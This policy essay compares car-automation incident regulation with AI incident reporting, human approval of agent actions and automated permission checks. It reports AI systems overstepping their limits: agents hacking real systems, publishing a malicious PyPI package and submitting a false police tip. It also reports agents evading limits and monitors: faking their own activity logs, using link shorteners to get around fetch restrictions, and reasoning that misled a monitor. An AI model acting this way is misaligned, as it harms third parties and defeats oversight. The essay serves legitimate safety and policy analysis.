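| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
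| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force; the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, usually to national authorities | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 in the most urgent cases | Waits for the high-risk rules, which start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

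Laws in New York, California and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. The main difference is reporting speed, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

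The EU's high-risk category covers AI used in areas such as hiring, education and migration, and AI built into some regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. The deadlines in *Article 73* run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, but the provider must report sooner if it establishes a likely causal link. When one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office supervises the system and receives serious-incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

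OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, though it may not have had to. The EU defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI notes that "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines, which don't bind companies or courts, add serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

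California learns little even from a reportable incident. On the form, companies give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether they were using the model internally. The public can't obtain these reports through records requests, and companies may redact what they call trade secrets before legislators see them (CalMatters, 2025). The state's first annual summary, with anonymised and combined figures, is due on 1 January 2027. NHTSA publishes more than this about Tesla's crashes, even with three fields redacted.

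California may soon require more of AI developers. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the hack. The governor's September order told officials to recommend a wider definition of a reportable incident, and his office announced further steps towards mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would still have to vote to change the definition in the law.

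The Institute for Law & AI wants the new definition to list observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not anyone is harmed. This would bring SB 53 much closer to NHTSA's order, whose reporting triggers include events that are easy to verify, such as an airbag deploying. A company can likewise usually establish whether its agent entered somebody else's server.

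### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October, in a report on unintended actions its models took during tests and internal use. The tip was marked as spam and probably did little harm, but Fortune (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

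A car crash is much harder to miss than many other AI failures. It leaves wreckage, injured people and usually a police report, yet Ford took weeks to learn of its two fatal BlueCruise crashes. An AI system's false entry in a web form leaves only a line in a log. Other harms may leave no obvious sign. For example, a person who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never connect it with what happened later. A count of AI incidents will therefore miss far more than a count of crashes does, mostly cases that leave little evidence.

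None of California's four categories fits the false tip. Even if one did, the company would have 15 days to report it from the date of discovery, so failing to notice it for two months would not break the deadline. Haiku might also be exempt because SB 53 covers only incidents involving models above the computing threshold. The Institute for Law & AI recommends covering all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models and requiring reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. A simpler addition would be to ask for the date of discovery as well as the date of the incident. Regulators could then measure how long each company took to discover an incident.

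The crash data reported under NHTSA's order don't include miles driven, so nobody can calculate crash rates from them. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers has an advantage over carmakers because it already counts the requests it handles and could report that number along with the incidents. The rate would still be hard to interpret, because an hour of an agent's work on the open internet is riskier than a thousand requests to fix spelling.

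### The case against heavy reporting duties

Trade groups opposed these laws from the start. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called California's bill "untethered to measurable standards" and said its vague reporting duties would add to companies' work, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). He was right that the duties were vague, as the argument over the OpenAI hack has since confirmed. His complaint about added work is weaker because the form has only four questions and the reporting threshold is very high, but it would be stronger if California lowered the threshold.

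If one company's agents carried out 100 million tasks a day, and one task in a million included an unauthorised action, reporting each of them would produce 36,500 reports a year. That is about ten times as many as NHTSA expects for partial automation from the whole car industry. Most would be trivial, and officials could easily overlook the few that mattered. Automatic braking involves the same trade-off, but a needless report does much less harm than a needless stop on a highway. This favours a low reporting threshold, provided someone has time to read the reports.

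Short reporting deadlines also have drawbacks. NHTSA relaxed its one-day deadline to five days partly because it often did not follow up for several days. New York's 72-hour deadline will similarly achieve little unless its new office acts on the reports it receives. The engineers who write the report may also be the ones trying to stop the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief initial notice, a full report once the company has dealt with the problem, and periodic reports for less urgent events.

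The most serious objection is that reporting can penalize companies that monitor their systems closely. Tesla's data link already inflates its share of the crash reports, and an AI company that watches its agents closely will likewise find more incidents than one that doesn't. The Institute for Law & AI suggests borrowing from aviation, where people who report their own mistakes can be protected from penalties. This would encourage reporting, but if the protection were too broad, a careless company could escape punishment by confessing, so it would have to exclude recklessness and concealment.

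Some critics accept reporting but want a single national rule. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would override the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois and set federal duties instead. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that if a court struck down the federal duties, the override of state laws could remain in force on its own. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency, rather than stricter regulation, as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

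### Recording what the system did

Compulsory recorders capture basic measurements such as a car's speed, but the most useful data from the Philadelphia crash existed only because Ford had chosen to save it.

AI developers could collect much better evidence about failures than crash investigators can. They can log every instruction an agent receives and every action it takes. If they also keep the exact version of the model, they can rerun it in the same situation a thousand times and count how often it does the same thing, which investigators can't do with a highway crash.

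The law so far requires AI developers to keep few records of incidents. California's SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted copies of the safety documents they publish, but not incident logs. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, once the postponed rules apply. The Institute for Law & AI wants California to require developers to preserve incident evidence for five years.

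Keeping logs of AI systems raises two problems that have no close parallel in cars. The first is tampering. Some of OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs, while a cruise control can't edit the crash recorder, so a separate system that the agent can't reach has to keep the log. The second is privacy. A car's recorder is triggered by the impact and saves a few seconds around the crash, but an AI company that doesn't yet know an incident has happened can preserve the evidence only by keeping everything, which for a chatbot would include millions of private conversations. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full logs only when an agent acts on outside websites and computers, which would cover cases like the false tip.

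### Recalling a model

Tesla's 2023 recall reached nearly all the cars it covered, but it is still unclear whether the remedy worked. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can reach every user at once by withdrawing the model or restoring an earlier version. Like Tesla and Waymo, though, it would have difficulty proving that a new version had fixed the problem.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to providing for compulsory recalls. It lets authorities restrict a system's distribution or order its withdrawal, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. California's SB 53 includes no recall power, but the state's governor has since ordered work towards an AI "kill switch", as announced in *Governor Newsom issues executive order to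 accelerate independent oversight* (2026).

None of this works for a model whose weights the developer has released. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them, copy them and remove the model's safeguards. The developer can publish a corrected version, and websites can stop hosting the old one. But while car owners generally want their brakes fixed, people who want a model's dangerous ability have no reason to switch. The closest case among cars is openpilot, because outside developers modify and install its published code without needing comma.ai's permission.

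A recall also produces a public document that names the product, the defect and the remedy. AI companies could file a similar document whenever they changed a model for safety reasons, even if no regulator could order the change. Tesla and Rivian both left the space for the cause blank in theirs, so that field would have to be mandatory, even if the company could only write that it didn't know.

### Approval before sale, or correction afterwards

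In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its own cars meet federal standards and sells them without first seeking NHTSA's approval. No federal performance standard covers partial automation as a whole, so in practice the agency judges these systems after crashes and complaints.

In Europe, a national authority must approve a partial automation system under UN Regulation 171 before the maker can sell it. The Dutch authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving under this regulation in April 2026, and Popa reported in September that an EU-wide vote was expected in October. China also requires approval before sale. In September 2025, its industry ministry published a draft of a compulsory safety standard for partial automation that includes track tests, road tests and rules on driver monitoring. The ministry planned to apply the standard from 2027.

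Requiring approval makes a company prove its product is safe before anyone is exposed to it. American drivers had been using versions of Full Self-Driving for years by the time the Dutch approved it. But European regulators could learn from the American crashes, and if every country had waited, there would have been less evidence to judge the system by. Approval also doesn't guarantee openness, since the Dutch authority has kept its safety review secret. No study shows whether requiring approval first leads to fewer crashes with stopped vehicles.

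For AI models, US practice is close to self-certification. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government some means to check them. The EU also lets companies release general-purpose models without prior approval, but it can act against them later. China is stricter and requires a security assessment and registration for many chatbots before public release.

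An approval process would be harder to run for AI than for cars. A car has one task, and an examiner can list most of the things it must not hit. Examiners have no such list for a general model, and the same action can be right in one setting and wrong in another. OpenAI, for example, had told its agents to hack, but as KQED put it, "They were not told to leave the building." Even for cars, tests can leave gaps. The 2022 Mach-E did well in braking tests, but these gave little indication of how it would respond to a stopped Honda when traveling at 75 mph. AI companies also update their models often, and each update could need a new examination.

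The case for checking an AI model before release is strongest when a company plans to publish the weights, because it cannot recall them if it later finds a mistake. It could still withdraw a model kept on its own servers. It therefore makes sense to require more evidence before weights are published, at least for the most capable models.

An approval rule tied to sale would not have applied to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI was using internally and did not intend to release. Carmakers test prototypes on closed tracks, where a failure usually stays on the track. To cover the testing of AI models, a regulator would have to set conditions on the tests, such as how securely the company isolates the model and who monitors it while it runs.

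## Design lessons for other AI systems

Reporting rules help people learn from past failures. Researchers have also used lessons from automated driving to work out how to design other AI systems to fail less often. Two of the most prominent are Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who testified for the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University.

### What Cummings and Koopman argue

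Cummings spent a period as a safety adviser at NHTSA and then set out five lessons in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, written in 2023:

- Replacing drivers moves human error from the road into the code.
- AI fails in ways that are hard to predict.
- A statistical estimate is no substitute for judgment when information is missing.
- A model needs maintenance because the world keeps changing.
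- Designers have to consider the effects on everything around the system.

One of her examples is a driverless car from the company Cruise that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Cruise said the software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected laser readings that located the rear correctly.

Cummings argues that these lessons apply to language models because they guess the next word from statistical patterns, as driving systems guess the next steering input. This describes newer end-to-end driving models fairly well, but not the cruise control in the Culver City crash, which sped up because of a rule engineers had written. Collisions with stopped vehicles were also predictable, since a 2007 Cadillac manual warned of them.

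Her third lesson, that language models can't assess whether their own estimates are good enough to act on, has held up worst. In one of the 2026 incidents described below, a model worked out that it was attacking a real company and stopped. The fourth lesson has held up better. Another model in those incidents took the date 2026 on a computer as proof that its surroundings were fake, presumably because its training data came from earlier years.

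Koopman writes mainly about "embodied AI", meaning machine learning in machines that act on the physical world. According to the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo's summary of his June 2026 talk, engineers should stop treating safety as one total risk to minimise and instead meet several constraints at once. In slides, Koopman (2024) asks whether negligent driving is acceptable in a robotaxi that is safer than people on average, and whether its risks may fall mostly on one group. He notes that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents involving San Francisco's fire department were in the Tenderloin, a poor district. That count can't show that the risk was concentrated there without data on how many miles robotaxis drove in the district. Under his approach, though, hitting a parked fire truck matters even if it barely changes the overall crash rate.

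Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* gives the opposing view. People notice when a self-driving car misbehaves, but not the drunk-driving crashes that no longer happen, so strict constraints could delay a product that saves lives overall. This is a good argument where there is evidence of a net benefit, but the insurers' study of Nissans and BMWs did not find a net benefit from partial automation. Cummings wants regulators to set operating limits and hire people who understand the technology, but she doesn't want a ban or even a pause.

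### People who approve what an agent does

Drivers pay less attention when they rarely have to intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who supervise AI agents become less attentive in the same way. The usual safeguard is for the agent to ask permission before it runs a command, sends a message or deletes a file.

The largest test of this safeguard comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's programming agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), while an automated check by a language model caught 937 (89%).

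Having a person review the commands after the automated check would have added almost nothing. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the software missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the software's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Evidently, people tended to miss the same commands as the software.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That looks like fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic used the results to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check. But Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of these requests in real use, which is consistent with the test results.

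People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

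The two studies differ in many ways, but the frequency of bad actions probably explains part of the gap. In Yan's study, bad actions made up more than a third of the total, while Anthropic's testers saw one among dozens of harmless requests. Viewers in the driving studies that the NTSB cited also missed far more hazards when hazards were rare. Another difference is that Yan's assistant described each action in plain language, whereas programming agents often show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

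Yan also let one group write standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. For private data, some of the most cautious people had chosen "never", which left more lenient people to answer the requests. That can't explain much of the spending result, because 31 of 35 people chose "ask me" for spending. Of those 31, 61% bought the lounge pass, compared with 32% of the people who were asked to approve every action. Choosing to be asked may have made people feel that they had already been careful.

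Doctors who check AI advice have a similar problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

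A trial in ordinary practice provides some contrary evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had prepared the consultation, so the doctors were probably not copying its assessments. But the trial did not test whether doctors would catch planted errors.

This lesson applies well to AI agents. Unlike a car, an agent can wait for a person to review its actions. A driver has perhaps two seconds to notice a stopped truck, while someone reviewing a command can take an hour. In practice, people don't use that time. When Yan's participants had to approve every action, they spent about eight seconds on each.

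Asking users for approval less often, and about larger decisions, may help. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run single commands but 39% of the plans it proposes. Many of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a graded approach in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. The watching requirement most resembles partial driving automation and probably has the same weakness.

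### A barrier that was not there

According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer was for highways, but the car let George McGee use it on a rural road. The same problem arises in other AI systems when a limit exists only in the model's instructions, or only in its developers' belief about how they set up a test.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave the first account of such a case in July. Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could hack by having them break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. It told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September. In all, the models broke into real systems in seven test runs, working for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each.

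In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the email address, but it tried and failed to find the money for a phone number. It eventually found a free email provider and published the package, which 15 real computers installed. One belonged to a security company, and the model used a password or key taken from that computer to get into the company's database.

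In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and edited what it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but went on attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies shown the same computer output without the rest of the task were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

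The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since one outside partner had built all four tests. Both explanations can be right, because a closed network connection would have prevented every incident, and a better-behaved model would have done less damage on an open one. Someone could also have checked the connection before the tests began by trying to reach an outside website.

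The July prompts are imperfect evidence that instructions fail, because they described a barrier that did not exist but never forbade attacks on outside systems. A later simulation is a better test, because it specified which systems were in scope and made the task impossible to complete within them. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Instructions still have some effect. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised.

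The lesson that limits belong in the system therefore also applies to agents, but it is harder to apply because agents sometimes look for ways around their limits, while a car doesn't look for a way around the map that restricts it to approved highways. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

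Many useful tasks also require the access that makes an agent dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Limiting an agent to certain folders or websites also doesn't define its task. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked.

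Whatever enforces an agent's limits should not rely on the agent's account of its actions. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the PyPI attack, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the target as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half of them.

### Fewer interruptions, more misses

To avoid false alarms, Ford programmed its cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed. Anthropic made a similar choice in the automated check for Claude Code, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the rates of both false alarms and misses. The public doesn't have both rates for the braking software in any of the crashes.

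The check has two stages. A fast filter blocks when in doubt, and a slower one re-examines whatever the fast one flagged. Anthropic measured needless blocks on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

| Version of the check | Harmless actions blocked, per 10,000 | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions before 20 needless blocks |
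|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 850 | 6.6% | About 235 |
| Both stages | 40 | 17% | 5,000 |

The last column is calculated from the first. It matters because Claude Code goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session. With the fast filter alone, a user with a long task would soon be approving commands by hand, which people do badly. This is a good reason to accept more misses, but it has no close parallel in emergency braking.

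If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second stage avoids about 810 needless blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. The second stage is worth having only if that action does less harm than roughly 780 needless blocks. A needless block usually just makes the agent retry once, so the trade is sensible when a scratch file is at stake and terrible when a company's customer records are, and one threshold can't suit both. Anthropic has since made the check always block sending code or passwords to outsiders, and a user who wants to do that must leave the mode or run the command personally.

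With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger. For instance, it had identified that a command would overwrite shared work, but had wrongly treated a vague request to "clean up" as permission. A lower threshold for danger would not fix that mistake.

Annoyance also affects how companies train models. Anthropic built two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left those tasks out of the other's training and penalised that version for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on the safety tests of the time, so Anthropic chose it. The company now says that leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's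 behaviour in the PyPI attack.

Of the four lessons, this one transfers most directly, because the same arithmetic applies to brakes and to software that blocks commands. It is also easier for an AI company to act on than for a carmaker, because the company can test a new threshold on millions of recorded actions in an afternoon, while a carmaker needs years of driving to encounter enough stopped trucks.

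### Names, fluency and trust

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla had misled consumers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The case was about advertising, so the department did not have to show that the terms had caused a crash. Cummings has made the same complaint, saying that buyers expect the car to do various things for them, "and then it turns out that it doesn't" (George Mason University, 2023).

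A chatbot's name probably affects users' trust less than the way it writes. Unlike a car, a chatbot can persuade people to trust it through the confident, well-written text it produces every time they use it. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. They also cite research on flattering chatbots, which agreed with users more often than human judges did and which users trusted more.

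Training users may not be enough to counter this. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Those whose suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose suggestions were correct. The physicians were clearly vulnerable to these errors even after the course, which is a much stronger safeguard than an owner's manual. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

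This evidence doesn't establish that fluency itself causes the extra trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls that concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The radiologists also followed bad advice that was given as a simple category rather than polished prose. They may have been responding to the "AI" label, the ten correct suggestions at the start, or both.

The lesson about marketing applies only partly to other AI systems. A regulator can forbid a misleading name, and an AI company that advertises an agent as safe to leave unsupervised deserves the same scrutiny as Tesla. Regulating a confident tone would be much harder, because the same tone is appropriate when the answer is right. A company could measure how much tone matters by randomly assigning users to plainer or more hesitant versions of the same answers, some of them wrong, and counting how many errors each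 group caught.

### No equivalent of stopping

When a car's software is unsure, slowing down is usually a good choice, though even for cars it has costs. Cummings describes a driver trapped among 20 Cruise cars that had stopped after losing their connection to the company's control centre, and cars that stop in the road can delay fire engines. Still, engineers can design a car around this one fallback.

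A language model has no single action that is safe in most situations. If it refuses a medical question, the person asking may go without help they need. If an agent halts halfway through moving a database, it may leave the records in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Sometimes an agent can't halt at all. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Every agent should at least have a way to abort a task.

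A model that can stop must also do so reliably when it should. In another incident, an internal research model identified its target as real and ended the attack. When researchers reran the model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack.

The other large difference is that a car's task is narrow. Engineers can list most of what it must not hit, and a stopped vehicle in the lane is a hazard on any road. For an agent, the same command can be routine or disastrous depending on the context. Uploading code to a team's private store is ordinary work, but may expose the company's secrets if the store is public. Koopman's constraints are useful here because engineers can write some of them without knowing the task, such as a ban on sending passwords to strangers, though they can't write a complete list.

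Agents, unlike cars, can undo some of their actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether an action is reversible. A developer can go further and have the agent work on a copy of the files, which a person compares with the original before accepting the changes. This works well for code and documents, but it doesn't help with an email already sent or a package that 15 computers have already installed.
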